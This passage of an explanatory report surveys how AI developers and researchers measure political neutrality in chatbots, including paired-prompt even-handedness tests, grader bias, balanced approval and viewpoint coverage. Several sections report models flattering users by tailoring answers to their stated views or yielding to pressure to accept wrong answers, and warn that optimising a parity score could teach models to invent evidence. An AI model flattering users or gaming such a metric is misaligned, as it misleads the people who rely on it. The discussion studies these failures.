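The corpus still affects how hard the standard is to meet. If nearly all the Uyghur text about a policy praises it, a model may write a fluent speech for the policy and a thin, repetitive one against it. The thin speech is a fault under viewpoint parity, though it would not be under a standard based on corpus frequency. But identifying the fault doesn't supply the arguments that the corpus lacks.

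The ideological Turing test, which the economist Bryan Caplan proposed in 2011, is a demanding way to test parity. A person passes by presenting an opposing position so well that its supporters can't tell that the person isn't one of them. To apply it to a model, researchers could mix the model's essays against rent control with essays by real opponents, and ask other opponents to pick out the model's. If they did no better than chance, the model would pass. This would catch a failure that comparing length and polish would miss. An essay against rent control might be long and fluent but argue mainly that landlords deserve higher profits, when most opponents would say that rent control reduces the supply of housing.

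Anthropic's *Measuring political bias in Claude* (2025) lists passing this test among the company's aims for its model. The evaluation in the same post is less demanding because the answers are judged by another language model, not by people who hold the views.

### Anthropic's paired-prompt test

Each pair of prompts in Anthropic's test makes a request on one topic from two opposing political positions. One pair, for example, is about Democratic and Republican healthcare policies. The 1,350 pairs cover 150 topics and nine kinds of task, including persuasive essays, evaluations of evidence, questions about the model's opinion, stories and jokes.

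The model answers both prompts, and Claude Sonnet 4.5 grades the answers on three criteria. The main one is even-handedness, or whether both answers help the user with similar depth, engagement and strength of evidence. Three detailed paragraphs for one side and a few bullet points for the other would score badly. The second criterion is whether an answer acknowledges opposing perspectives, and the third is whether the model refuses. Refusals need a separate measure because a model that refused every prompt would treat both sides alike.

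| Model | Even-handedness | Ran with its company's system prompt |
|---|---|---|
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 97% | No |
| Grok 4 | 96% | Yes |
| Claude Opus 4.1 | 95% | Yes |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 94% | Yes |
| GPT-5 | 89% | No |
| Llama 4 Maverick | 66% | Yes |

Llama 4's score means that it answered about 460 of the 1,350 pairs unequally, compared with about 40 for Gemini. The last column matters because a system prompt, the instructions a model receives before every conversation, can change the result appreciably. Claude's system prompt includes an instruction to be even-handed, but GPT-5 ran without one, so the gap between them may partly reflect this difference.

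Llama 4 also refused most often (9 percent), while Grok 4 hardly ever refused. Claude Opus 4.1 acknowledged opposing perspectives most often, in 46 percent of its answers. A higher figure may not be better, since someone who asks for a persuasive essay may not want the other side's case in it. Parity requires only that the caveats don't appear mainly on one side.

Two answers are never equal in every respect, so the designers of a test for equal treatment must decide which differences count. Anthropic points out that if both answers had to contain words like "although" in the same position, hardly any model would pass, while comparing only length would miss persuasive wording on one side. It describes its three criteria as a compromise between these extremes.

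The average score can also hide failures concentrated in a few topics. If each topic has nine pairs, a model could fail every pair on seven topics, including abortion and immigration, and still score 95 percent. Anthropic weights all pairs equally but suggests that an ideal test might give more weight to the topics the public cares about most. The average doesn't show which side received the worse answers either. A model that gives conservatives the worse answer in 10 percent of pairs scores 90 percent, the same as one that gives each side the worse answer in 5 percent.

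### OpenAI's test of slanted questions

A month before Anthropic published its test, OpenAI published *Defining and evaluating political bias in LLMs* (2025), which tests for a different kind of equality. Anthropic's grader compares two answers with each other, while OpenAI's scores each answer separately against written rules. OpenAI then checks whether the scores change with the slant of the question.

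The test has about 500 prompts, five on each of 100 topics. The researchers took the topics from the platforms of the major American parties and from cultural issues such as parenting. For each topic they wrote a neutral question, two mildly slanted ones (one liberal and one conservative) and two emotionally charged ones (again one of each). For example, the charged liberal question about the border includes the phrase "racist border militarization", and the charged conservative one begins "Our country is being invaded".

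GPT-5 in its reasoning mode then grades the answers for five kinds of bias:

- dismissing the user's viewpoint, beyond disagreeing about facts
- escalating, by adopting and amplifying the political language of the question
- presenting political opinions as the model's own
- covering one side more than another where several legitimate views exist and the user didn't ask for only one
- refusing a political question without a valid reason

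The grader combines these into a score from 0 to 1, where lower is better. The older models o3 and GPT-4o scored 0.138 and 0.107 at worst, and OpenAI says GPT-5's scores are about 30 percent lower. Even the reference answers that OpenAI's researchers wrote as examples of objectivity scored above 0, so a small score isn't necessarily a sign of bias.

Answers to neutral and mildly slanted questions showed little bias, while answers to charged questions showed a moderate amount, most often as personal opinions, one-sided coverage and escalation. Charged liberal questions reduced the objectivity of answers more than charged conservative ones did across the model families tested. The models may join in more readily with liberal users, but the difference could also come from the questions, which aren't mirror images of each other and may not be equally inflammatory to readers.

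OpenAI also applied the grader to a sample of real traffic and estimated that less than 0.01 percent of all ChatGPT responses show signs of political bias. Most ChatGPT responses have nothing to do with politics, however. Anthropic's *Preparing for the 2026 US midterms* (2026) found that 5.75 percent of US conversations on Claude.ai touched on politics, policy or social issues. If the share is similar on ChatGPT, OpenAI's estimate would mean that fewer than about one in 575 political responses show signs of bias, which is still low. The estimate excludes answers that depend on web search, where the choice of sources can also introduce a slant.

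Edwards (2025), in *OpenAI wants to stop ChatGPT from validating users’ political views*, objected that OpenAI never defines bias and mostly tries to stop certain behaviours, such as acting as if the model had opinions or amplifying the user's emotional language. That fairly describes three of the five measures, which concern how the model speaks more than what it says. A chatbot could avoid all three behaviours and still choose its facts from one side. Only the measure of one-sided coverage would detect that, and the grader can apply it only after deciding which views are legitimate.

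### Scores in 2026

Claude models have since come close to the maximum on Anthropic's test. In April, Anthropic's *An update on our election safeguards* (2026) reported scores of 95 percent for Claude Opus 4.7 and 96 percent for Claude Sonnet 4.6. In September, Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Fable 5.1 and Claude Mythos 5.1, which are one model with different safeguards, reported 98.3 percent without a system prompt, compared with 94.9 percent for Mythos 5. The improvement came from requests for humorous stories that argue a political position and requests to convince the user of something. Refusals fell from 5.1 to 2.1 percent.

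By October, Anthropic's even-handedness score was 99 percent for Claude Opus 5.5, Sonnet 5.5 and Haiku 5.5, according to The Stochastic Parrot's *Anthropic's 99% Even-Handedness Score and a 36-Pair Mirror-Prompt Test Beside It* (2026). The Stochastic Parrot, an automated news site, also tested two of these models on 36 prompt pairs of its own. A grader from outside Anthropic judged between 34 and 36 of the pairs even-handed. With so few pairs, even a perfect result is compatible with a true rate of about 90 percent. In repeated runs, the site found stronger evidence of unequal answers from OpenAI's GPT-6 Luna than from Claude, for which it retested one pair.

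The rise from 95 to 99 percent is about 54 pairs out of 1,350. Anthropic updates the evaluation between releases, so changes to the test may explain some of the rise. With scores this high, the test can hardly distinguish one good model from another, and Anthropic also trains its models for the quality the test measures. An outside check would therefore be more informative than a further one-point gain. In April, Anthropic said three organisations, including The Future of Free Speech at Vanderbilt University and the Foundation for American Innovation, were working with it on a broader review.

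The test also doesn't reflect what most people ask. According to Anthropic's *Looking back on the 2026 midterms* (2026), on Election Day about 10 percent of US conversations on Claude.ai touched on politics, and most people with election questions wanted information, such as how to register or where a candidate stood. They were much more likely to ask for help deciding how to vote in judicial races and on ballot measures. These contests are often data voids, in which one campaign's website may dominate search results. Equal essays on gun control don't show whether a model would treat two county court candidates equally when only one has a website.

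### The same topics in sixteen languages

Both companies concentrated on American politics. In *Clash of Languages*, Amayuelas, Siatras and colleagues (2026) tested 11 models in 16 languages on 14 topics, including democracy, immigration and renewable energy, to see whether what a model treats as neutral text changes with the language.

For every combination of model, language and topic, they had the model write ten passages for a position, ten against it and ten neutral ones. They converted each passage into a list of numbers that represents its meaning, and trained a simple classifier to tell the passages for the position from those against it. Then they applied the classifier to the neutral passages. If it gives a neutral passage a probability *p* of belonging to the "for" side, the passage scores 2*p* − 1, which is 0 when the passage lies exactly between the two sides. The average of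 the ten scores is the neutral point for that combination. (The researchers repeated this with three ways of representing meaning, put the results on a common scale and averaged them.)

They then divided the variance of the scores, a measure of how widely they spread, among its sources.

| Source | Share of all variance | Share of systematic variance |
|---|---|---|
| Differences among passages by the same model, in the same language, on the same topic | 88.0% | – |
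| Language, including its interaction with topic | 7.4% | 62% |
| Topic | 3.1% | 26% |
| Model, including all its interactions | 1.4% | 12% |

Language therefore explains about five times as much of the variance as the choice of model, but only within the 12 percent that is systematic. The other 88 percent comes mostly from the prompts. The ten neutral prompts in each group differed in wording, genre and the aspect of the topic they mentioned, and the 88 percent share hardly changed when the researchers removed the randomness from the models' word choice. One answer to one prompt therefore reveals very little about a model's overall slant. A slanted answer is still faulty, but a different prompt on the same topic might have produced the opposite slant.

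Shifting all of a model's answers in a given language by the same amount cannot correct its lean on every topic, because the direction of the lean changes with the topic. Relative to each topic's average across languages, the neutral point in Japanese lay 0.96 units toward the case against democratic governance but 0.49 units toward the case for regulating AI. Shifting Japanese 0.96 units toward the "for" side would correct democracy but leave AI regulation 1.45 units off. Arabic leaned the other way on both topics, by 0.71 units toward the case for democracy and 0.11 units toward the case against regulating AI. A constant lean for each language accounts for only 1.0 of the 7.4 percentage points that involve language, so even perfect fixed corrections would leave most of the differences in place.

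The cause of the pattern is unknown. An average of ten models predicted the eleventh's pattern fairly well (a correlation of 0.61), which would make sense if they had all learned from similar text. But they also all received the same translated prompts, in a single version produced by Claude Opus 4.7. Replacing a neutral phrase such as "about" with an equivalent such as "concerning" moved the neutral point by 0.163 units, compared with 0.284 for a change of language and 0.085 for a change of model. So translation could explain some of the language effect, though probably not all of it.

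Because the model writes both extremes itself, the method cannot detect a shift that affects all three kinds of passage. A one-sided corpus can produce this kind of shift. For example, a model that has learned about a government almost entirely from that government's newspapers might write a glowing case for the government, a case against it that lists only minor complaints, and a neutral passage halfway between them. The neutral point would be 0, although most outside readers would find the neutral passage far too favourable. The comparisons by Waight and colleagues between answers in Chinese and English are more useful for detecting such a shift, because they don't rely on the model's own account of the two sides.

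Amayuelas and colleagues also had Gemini 3 Flash grade 12,318 pairs of the "for" and "against" passages using a version of Anthropic's method. It rated 85.5 percent of the pairs even overall, but only 60 to 75 percent on gender, immigration and climate change, which are among the most disputed subjects and were the worst topics for every model. When the two passages were uneven, the better one argued for the position 11.5 times as often as against it.

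### Equal essays about an invented event

Equal treatment can go wrong when the two sides of a pair are a falsehood and its denial, as with the invented death of the Danish F-16 instructor Jepp Hansen. Suppose one user asks a model for a persuasive essay arguing that a Russian missile killed Hansen in Kryvyi Rih, and another asks for one arguing that Hansen never existed. The model writes two equally long and gripping essays. The first describes grieving colleagues and an official cover-up, and the second cites the Danish military's records.

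A grader following the instructions that Amayuelas and colleagues adapted from Anthropic would probably give this pair full marks. For arguments, the instructions tell the grader to consider evidence, persuasiveness and ultimately "whether someone reading it would be convinced". Accuracy appears only in the criteria for explanations, analysis, advice and information. The instructions ask for specific evidence, but a grader without access to other sources can't easily tell an invented witness from a real one.

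An honest model would score worse. It has no evidence for the first essay, so it might decline, write something thin or add a note that the story is false, and any of these would make the pair uneven. When Amayuelas and colleagues reviewed some of their graders' disagreements by hand, they counted it as unequal treatment if an answer surrounded one side's arguments with disclaimers. A model that refused both users would pass, even though the second user only wanted to defend the truth. On a pair like this, the test rewards false balance, and training a model to maximise the score would teach it to invent evidence.

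Defenders of parity can reply that nobody would put such a pair in a test. Anthropic's topics are political controversies, and it aims for Claude to be factually accurate on every topic and to give several perspectives where there is no empirical or moral consensus. OpenAI likewise penalises one-sided coverage only where multiple legitimate viewpoints exist. These limits are sensible, but somebody has to decide whether a consensus exists or a viewpoint is legitimate, and parity was attractive because it seemed to make such decisions unnecessary. In practice, both companies use some other standard to decide where parity applies.

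A second reply is that writing a persuasive essay doesn't imply that its claims are true. A debating student may want the best case for a position they reject, and the request makes clear that the essay will be one-sided. This is a good defence of writing essays for opposing sides of most disputes, including some that the evidence has nearly settled. It is a much weaker defence of writing about an invented news event, since anyone can remove the request and publish the essay as a report.

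Where the boundary lies matters a great deal to a government that spreads propaganda. If a model weights views by their frequency in the corpus, the government has to produce most of the text on a subject to get most of the weight. If the model instead applied parity to every disputed claim, the government would have an incentive to invent controversies, because it would need only enough text to make its story look like one side of a dispute to receive half the space.

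Most state claims are harder to classify than a report that a nonexistent man has died. A model could reasonably write an essay on each side of whether China is a democracy, for example. But equally good essays would not show that the model is free of the government's slant, because it might still give the official line when asked directly, "Is China an autocracy?" A parity test therefore has to include ordinary questions as well as requests for arguments, and compare the answers the model gives to people on each side.

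### Who chooses the two sides

Whoever writes the prompts decides what the sides are, and a careless choice can determine the result. *Clash of Languages* generates its prompts automatically by inserting a topic and a word such as "supporting" or "against" into templates. One template produces a request for an editorial against gender equality policies. Many conservatives who oppose quotas or particular school policies would say they support equality and would not recognise this as their side. If a model writes that editorial reluctantly, the grader marks the pair as uneven, even though the model might have argued well against quotas.

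Another template can produce a request for "a report opposing climate change". Most people would read this as a request for the environmentalist side, but the design counts it as a request for the other side. Prompts like this may explain some of the low score on climate change.

The best protection is to publish the prompts. Anthropic has published its pairs and grading instructions, so a critic who thinks a pair misrepresents conservatives or socialists can rewrite it and run the test again. OpenAI's use of party platforms also helps, because the parties then choose some of the issues. A developer could go further and have members of each side write the prompts for their own position, as the ideological Turing test suggests.

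Governments may also try to decide what counts as a side. Axios' *Anthropic tries to measure bot bias* describes an executive order by President Trump that requires companies doing business with the US government to supply chatbots free of political bias. The order's definition of bias refers to the government's own position on contested matters such as diversity programmes. A test that used this definition would measure how far a chatbot agrees with the government, which is the companies' customer.

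A pair also covers only two views. A test on Taiwan's future could set unification with China against formal independence and omit keeping the status quo, which many people in Taiwan prefer. A model might then write excellent essays for both sides but dismiss the third position as indecision. Pairs drawn from the platforms of two American parties also leave out libertarian and socialist views, and anything the two parties agree on.

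Comparing more pairs of positions solves part of the problem. With *n* positions there are *n*(*n* − 1)/2 pairs, so three positions need three pairs and ten need 45. This is practical when models produce and grade the answers. But the list of positions has no obvious limit, and a model that gave equal treatment to every view anyone has expressed would have to write as carefully for a flat Earth as for a round one. To limit the list, a developer has to consider how many people hold a view or how well qualified its supporters are, which brings back the standards that equal treatment was meant to replace.

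### Disputes outside American politics

Anthropic acknowledges that its evaluation focuses on current US politics and doesn't assess international disputes. OpenAI also began with American English, but reports early results suggesting that its five kinds of bias appear in other regions too. That may well be true, but the size or direction of these biases could still differ by region, and the changes from topic to topic that Amayuelas and colleagues found are a good reason to expect that.

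The method doesn't depend on American parties. *Poli-Bias* (2026) applies it to international conflicts, with the two countries in place of left and right. A Claude model compares the answers for each country on five dimensions, scores the inconsistency from 0 to 3 and identifies which country benefits. A refusal counts as unequal treatment only if the tested model refuses for one country and not the other. Such a test would detect the behaviour that Meta's Oversight Board found in models that wrote protest flyers against one country's leader but refused to write them against another's.

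Countries in a conflict may have behaved very differently. If one has invaded the other, a model that applies the same rules to both will criticise the invader more, and a grader that checks only whether both countries are described equally favourably would mistake this for bias. The grader needs some knowledge of what happened to judge whether the model applied the same rules.

### Models that grade other models

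Claude graded Claude's answers in Anthropic's test, and GPT-5 graded ChatGPT's in OpenAI's. A model might give higher scores to answers that resemble its own, or it might have the same political lean that the test is meant to detect.

Anthropic checked its results with other graders. Claude Sonnet 4.5 agreed with Claude Opus 4.1 on 94 percent of individual pairs and with GPT-5 on 92 percent, whereas human graders in a similar exercise agreed on 85 percent. The overall scores that Sonnet 4.5 and GPT-5 gave the models had a correlation of 0.86. Anthropic concludes that its results don't depend strongly on the choice of grader, and that model graders are more consistent than human graders.

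Raw agreement exaggerates the graders' consistency because most pairs are even. If two graders each call 90 percent of the pairs even, but pick which ones at random, they will agree on 0.9² + 0.1² = 82 percent. An agreement of 92 percent is then only a little over half of the way from chance to perfect agreement ((0.92 − 0.82)/(1 − 0.82) ≈ 0.56). The exact chance-corrected figure depends on how many pairs each grader called even, but it will be well below 92 percent.

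The largest remaining gap between GPT-5 and Claude as graders concerned Llama 4, according to the appendix to Anthropic's *Measuring political bias in Claude*. GPT-5 sometimes rated a pair even when one answer said only that the issue was complex and people disagreed, instead of doing what the user had asked. Claude rated these pairs uneven. Amayuelas and colleagues found a similar disagreement between Gemini 3 Flash and GPT-5.4-mini. On the same 2,419 pairs, Gemini rated 85.9 percent even and GPT-5.4-mini 97.2 percent. After correction for chance, their agreement was only 0.28. The researchers examined 12 of the pairs that only Gemini had rated uneven and agreed with Gemini on 11. In some of these, the model being graded had listed the requested arguments and then rebutted each one.

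An even-handedness score therefore means little without the name of the grader. A model could gain more than ten points because its developer chose a grader that counts any substantial text as help. Rankings and the list of weak topics depend less on the choice of grader, since the graders in *Clash of Languages* agreed on which topics were worst and which side did better.

Graders differed in how much they favoured their own answers. Amayuelas and colleagues compared each grader's verdicts on its own passages with the other two graders' verdicts on the same passages. Cohere's Command-A rated itself 12.9 percentage points more even-handed than the others did, while Gemini 3 Flash and GPT-5.4-mini were within half a point of the other graders' ratings. Using a grader from another developer is an easy precaution. *Poli-Bias* chose Claude because none of the tested models came from Anthropic,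 then repeated the grading with GLM-4.7, which is from a different model family. The study also hid the countries' names from the grader, which barely changed the scores, and had two people assess 50 pairs without seeing the grades.

A lean shared by all the graders is harder to deal with. *PoliticsBench* (2026) used three graders from across the political range of models: Grok 4.1 on the right, GPT-4.1-mini on the left and Claude 3.7 Sonnet in between. Their agreement was high, between 0.84 and 0.91 after correction for chance. The researchers gave them a clearly left-leaning answer, a clearly right-leaning one and a balanced one. The graders told the three apart, but didn't place the balanced answer at the centre of the scale and penalised the right-leaning answer heavily. Vlahos and colleagues also chose their graders partly for ideological variety, to reduce the risk that their results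 would reflect the similar politics of most leading models, though this helps only to the extent that the chosen models differ.

A shared lean would distort the scores in a parity test. A grader that rates left-wing arguments as more convincing will rate two equally good essays as favouring the left, and will rate a pair as equal when the right-wing essay is somewhat better. A model trained to score well with that grader would get excellent scores while tilting slightly to the right.

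Human graders could reveal such a tilt, but their lower agreement then needs a different interpretation from Anthropic's. Some of the disagreement is surely due to carelessness or fatigue, but some may arise because a conservative and a liberal who read the same two essays honestly differ about which makes the better case. If the graders' politics are unknown, averaging their judgments hides who objected to what.

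## Approval from both sides as the standard of balance

Graders' politics bias an evaluation less if researchers record each grader's views and keep the two sides' scores separate. Balanced approval does this by having people on each side of an issue rate the same answer. The answer counts as neutral if both sides rate it highly and about equally. As with viewpoint parity, nobody has to decide which side is right.

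*A Practical Definition of Political Neutrality for AI* (Stray, 2025) proposed the standard as a way to quantify Wikipedia's neutrality policy, which asks whether the main parties to a dispute would agree that a text presents their views accurately. Stray argues that the purpose of neutrality is to keep the trust of people who disagree, much as a mediator has to. Stray rejects the simpler definition of a neutral chatbot as one that never changes anybody's mind. A developer could train such a model by penalising every shift in how users intend to vote, but the model would then do best by withholding good arguments, or even lying, whenever the truth might persuade someone.

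### Maximum equal approval

Suppose a user asks whether a city should ban cars from its centre. Researchers show four possible answers to supporters and opponents of a ban, and average each group's approval on a scale from 0 to 1. (The numbers are invented.)

| Answer | Supporters | Opponents | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| A: argues for the ban | 0.80 | 0.40 | 0.40 |
| B: gives the best arguments on both sides | 0.68 | 0.66 | 0.02 |
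| C: says only that the issue is complex | 0.50 | 0.50 | 0 |
| D: argues against the ban | 0.45 | 0.78 | 0.33 |

An answer is on the Pareto frontier if no other answer does better with one group and at least as well with the other. C is not on it, because both groups prefer B. The other three are, because switching between any two of them pleases one group more and the other less. B is the neutral answer because it has the smallest difference in approval between the groups of any answer on the frontier. C has a smaller difference, but only because both groups are equally dissatisfied with it.

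Stray and colleagues call this *maximum equal approval*. Let *s*₁(*x*, *y*) and *s*₂(*x*, *y*) be the two groups' approval of answer *y* to question *x*, and let *P*(*x*) be the frontier. The neutral answer is then

arg min |*s*₁(*x*, *y*) − *s*₂(*x*, *y*)|, over all *y* in *P*(*x*).

"Arg min" means the answer that makes the expression smallest. If the frontier is continuous and each side has some answer it likes better than the other side does, exactly one point on the frontier has equal approval from both groups. But researchers can test only a few answers, so the one they select is always provisional. If a fifth answer scored 0.72 with supporters and 0.70 with opponents, B would drop off the frontier and no longer be the neutral answer.

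### The PARETO study

Stray and colleagues tested the idea on 20 American issues that depend largely on values, such as abortion, gun control and school vouchers. For each issue they chose a common survey question to sort people into two sides, and adapted ten questions from Reddit posts that ranged from neutral to strongly charged. They collected eight answers to each question. Five were the default answers of GPT-5.4, Claude Opus 4.6, Gemini 3 Flash, Grok 4.1 and Llama Maverick. GPT-5.4 also wrote the other three, one for each side and a balanced one that condensed those two into paragraphs of equal length and ended without taking a side.

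That made 1,600 answers. The researchers recruited 7,434 Americans, who each read four answers without knowing which model had written them. For each answer, they rated their agreement with seven statements, from "strongly disagree" (0) to "strongly agree" (1). The dataset, PARETO, contains 208,152 ratings. The main results use the ratings for the statement "I approve of this AI response".

| Answer | Approval, conservative side | Approval, liberal side | Issues where it was on the frontier | Issues where it was the neutral answer |
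|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude, default | 0.64 | 0.70 | 65% | 10% |
| Gemini, default | 0.62 | 0.69 | 35% | 15% |
| GPT, default | 0.60 | 0.72 | 75% | 15% |
| Grok, default | 0.60 | 0.61 | 5% | 0% |
| Llama, default | 0.59 | 0.70 | 50% | 0% |
| GPT, conservative | 0.74 | 0.48 | 85% | 0% |
| GPT, liberal | 0.47 | 0.75 | 70% | 0% |
| GPT, balanced | 0.68 | 0.69 | 85% | 60% |

On every issue, at least one kind of answer scored above 0.60 with both sides. The two sides' approval of the balanced answers differed by less than 5 percent on average, and each side's approval of them was less than 10 percent below its approval of answers that took its own side. This is encouraging for developers who fear users will abandon a balanced chatbot for one that agrees with them.

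"High approval" slightly overstates the result, though. On this scale, 0.5 means "neither agree nor disagree" and 0.75 means "agree", so a score of 0.60 is closer to indifference than to approval. Even people who read an answer written for their own side rated it only about 0.75, so there was little room for a higher score.

Every model's default answers leaned liberal except Grok's, which the two sides liked almost equally. But equal approval isn't enough, because both sides liked Claude's answers more. Grok's answers were also balanced only on average. Liberals liked them much more on abortion and universal basic income, and conservatives liked them much more on deportation and taxing the wealthy.

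The comparison with the defaults gives the balanced answers some advantage, because GPT-5.4 wrote them in two steps under detailed instructions, while the five models wrote their defaults with little more than a word limit. The result shows that a simple procedure can produce answers both sides accept, and most of the models could presumably follow it if their developers asked them to.

Balanced answers lost much more approval on some issues than on average. Moving from a one-sided to a balanced answer lowered conservatives' approval by 26 percent on abortion and liberals' approval by 14 percent on cutting police budgets. Stray and colleagues attribute these losses to people who object to any mention of the other side. One participant wrote of school vouchers that "there are not two sides of this coin". Answers to charged questions also got lower approval than answers to neutral ones.

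Sorting people by issue instead of by party mattered because most participants took a mixture of liberal and conservative positions on the four issues they saw. Opinions on labour unions and the death penalty also divided them rather differently from the usual left–right split. Sorting by issue could also let the method work in a country without two dominant parties. So far, however, the researchers have tried it only on Americans from the recruitment site Prolific, who were younger than the public and mostly women.

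### Measuring slant and coverage instead

People can also judge an answer by which party it favours. *Popular AI Models Show Partisan Bias When Asked to Talk Politics* (Harrison, 2025) describes a study in which Sean Westwood, Justin Grimmer and Andrew Hall put 30 political questions to 24 models from eight companies. Americans compared pairs of anonymous answers and said how each one leaned. According to Polarization Research Lab's *Model Slant dashboard shows how American partisans view LLMs* (2025), 10,007 people made 180,126 such judgements.

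On 18 of the 30 questions, users thought nearly all the models leaned left. Republicans saw a stronger slant than Democrats did, but Democrats also saw one in the models of seven of the eight companies. Users perceived the strongest slant in OpenAI's models, about four times that in Google's, and the second strongest in xAI's. These models were a year older than those in PARETO, and the question was different, which helps explain why the xAI result differs from PARETO's results for Grok.

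Perceived slant is a narrower test than balanced approval. A model that refused every political question might seem to favour nobody, yet few users would approve of its responses. A measure of slant also compares only two parties, so it can't detect an answer that offends both equally or leaves out everybody else.

Poole-Dayan, Wu and colleagues (2025), in *Benchmarking Overton Pluralism in LLMs*, measured what an answer leaves out. Taylor Sorensen and colleagues had introduced the underlying idea in *A Roadmap to Pluralistic Alignment* (2024), which calls a model Overton-pluralistic if it presents the whole range of reasonable answers to a question. (The Overton window is the range of opinions that a society treats as acceptable.)

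To find that range, Poole-Dayan and colleagues asked 1,208 Americans to write down their own views on three questions each, out of 60, and to vote on other participants' statements. A program grouped people who voted alike, and each group counted as one viewpoint. Participants also rated, from 1 to 5, how well the answers of eight models represented their own perspective. An answer covers a viewpoint if the group's average rating is at least 4, and its score is

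coverage = viewpoints covered / all viewpoints found.

A model's OvertonScore is its average coverage over all the questions. On gun control, for example, the program found six viewpoints. An answer that represented only the demand for stricter laws (61 percent of participants) and a mixed position (5 percent) would score 2/6, or 0.33. In a second version of the score, which weights viewpoints by their support, this answer would score 0.66.

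The models scored between 0.35 and 0.41. Covering a single viewpoint per question would have scored 0.17, so a typical answer represented a little over two viewpoints. Combining the coverage of all eight models would have raised the score to only 0.69. These figures are rather uncertain because some groups were very small. About 60 people answered each question, so the result for a viewpoint with 5 percent support depends on the ratings of roughly three people.

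In Westwood, Grimmer and Hall's data, models with better coverage tended to seem more slanted. The correlation between coverage and perceived neutrality was −0.41, though with only seven models this could easily be chance. OpenAI's o4-mini, for example, ranked as the second most slanted model on the earlier study's leaderboard, yet it covered the most viewpoints on the political questions the two studies share. Poole-Dayan and colleagues suggest that a bland centrist answer can seem neutral because it omits minority views, and that including those views makes an answer seem biased to some readers.

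Stray and colleagues object that an answer's coverage score always improves as it includes more perspectives, even if the answer becomes tediously long or one group's addition annoys another. *Pluralistic Alignment in Large Language Models* (2026) adds that a model can appear more pluralistic by inventing views that nobody supports, and that the target depends on who proposed the viewpoints. Balanced approval, however, can miss omitted viewpoints that coverage would detect. An answer on gun control that satisfied the two main camps could be the neutral one under maximum equal approval and still ignore the other viewpoints.

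### Vagueness and flattery

A model trained to win approval might learn to say as little as possible. Requiring high approval should prevent this, because an answer with no content, like answer C in the example, disappoints both sides. The evidence is less reassuring about answers with only a little content.

Westwood, Grimmer and Hall found that instructing models to be neutral made their answers seem less biased and of higher quality. Those answers used more words such as "complex" and "careful". Some were also more substantial. For example, a Google model gave strong arguments for and against the death penalty. It is therefore unclear how much the cautious vocabulary contributed to the better impression.

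The comments in PARETO suggest that people will approve of an answer that is fair in tone but thin on evidence. A language model sorted participants' reasons for liking an answer. Readers who liked a balanced answer mentioned its evidence in 3 percent of cases, compared with 10 percent for default answers, and its factual accuracy in 13 percent, compared with 24. They were also less likely to praise it for explaining concrete effects. Few people disliked the balanced answers (4 percent of cases), but those who did complained of poor clarity about twice as often as critics of the default answers. One in ten critics of the balanced answers objected to false balance.

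Flattery is harder to use against the standard when both groups read the same text, because one text can't agree with both. But a chatbot in real use often knows something about the person it is answering. Suppose it guessed each user's side correctly and gave everyone the matching one-sided answer from the PARETO study. Approval would be 0.74 among conservatives and 0.75 among liberals, which is higher than for the balanced answers and just as equal between the groups. A developer who measured balanced approval from users' ratings of their own conversations would conclude that this chatbot was more neutral than one that gave the balanced answers.

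Chatbots do adapt to users in this way. *Evaluating Language Model Pluralism through In-the-wild Crowd Discussions* (2026) found that models cover fewer viewpoints once a user has revealed a belief. *Auditing Political Alignment in LLM Assistants* (2026) studied six systems that would all look centrist on average but differed in which users they answered and what they told them. It proposes varying the user's stated identity at random and comparing the answers. A test of balanced approval must either do the same or show identical text to raters from both sides.

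Users are poor at noticing flattery. When participants in the PARETO study rated fairness instead of approval, they considered answers that argued only their own side about as fair as balanced ones, which scored at most 2 percent lower. Similarly, Steve Rathje and colleagues found in *Sycophantic AI increases attitude extremity and overconfidence* (2025) that people saw flattering chatbots as unbiased and disagreeable ones as highly biased.

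People may also penalise accuracy. Naveed and Fain (2026), in *Mind the Accuracy-Approval Gap*, gave one model four sets of instructions and had about 400 people either discuss policy with it or get its feedback on their emails. When a simulated user pressed it to accept a wrong answer, the version told to judge claims on their merits kept to the truth in 81.9 percent of cases. The version without special instructions did so in 59.6 percent, and the most flattering version in 8.7 percent. But participants found the most accurate version less respectful and less satisfying than the others. Extra flattery neither raised nor lowered approval compared with the ordinary version.

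### When propaganda has shaped the public

Balanced approval resists flooding in one respect, because the two groups count equally whatever their size. If a government's newspapers win over half of a policy's opponents, the opponents may shrink from 40 to 20 percent of the public, but their approval counts as much as before. If the developer had instead matched the model's answers to public opinion, the opponents' weight would have halved.

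That protection lasts only as long as researchers recognise the opponents as a side. Stray concedes that an adversary could make a position look more widely held than it is, perhaps by poisoning the training data. Stray and colleagues suggest using population surveys to choose the sides instead. Under the method they favour, if an answer has room for *k* positions, any like-minded group that makes up at least 1/*k* of the population is guaranteed representation. Representation depends on the number of people in a group rather than the plausibility of their ideas, so the developer's opinion of those ideas doesn't affect the choice.

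Frightened people may hide their opinions from such surveys, and *Self-Censorship in Authoritarian States* used list experiments to estimate how many do so in China. Researchers give one random group a few harmless statements, and another group the same statements plus one supporting the regime. Each person reports only how many statements they agree with, so nobody reveals a view on any single one. The difference between the groups' averages gives the share who support the regime. Direct questions overstated that support by 16 to 22 percentage points.

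An error of that size can remove a side entirely. Suppose 60 percent of a population support the government and 40 percent oppose it, but half of the opponents claim to be supporters. The survey would show 80 percent support and 20 percent opposition. If there is room for three positions, a group needs a third of the population to be guaranteed a place, so the opponents would be guaranteed one at 40 percent but not at 20. The hidden opponents would also be counted as supporters when they rate answers, and might be afraid to approve of an answer that criticizes the government. The sample would probably leave out exiles and prisoners.

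Honest ratings don't solve the problem if both sides believe the same falsehood. Suppose a government's newspapers have reported for years that a dam is safe, and the public is divided over whether to build a second one like it. Supporters want the electricity and opponents want to save a valley, but neither group has heard that independent engineers found cracks in the first dam. An answer that mentions the cracks may strike both groups as alarmist, while one that omits them offends nobody. If both groups prefer the answer that omits the cracks, the answer that mentions them isn't on the Pareto frontier of the two groups' approval.

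Stray and colleagues expect competition between the sides to push answers toward the facts, because people will object to misleading arguments, but they leave testing this to future research. Their expectation seems plausible for American gun control, where each side has its own media and knows the other's weak points. But it requires someone in the sample to know the missing fact, and a government that scripts the newspapers can keep nearly everyone from learning it.

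Restricting the standard to value questions is a partial answer. Stray and colleagues would ask people to rate answers about whether to tax carbon, but not about whether the climate is changing, and presumably not about whether a dam has cracks. The plainest falsehoods would therefore not be put to a vote. But whether to build a second dam is a value question that depends on facts about the first, and Stray and colleagues say that facts and values are deeply entangled in most controversies. Somebody would still have to check an answer's facts before asking either side to approve of it.

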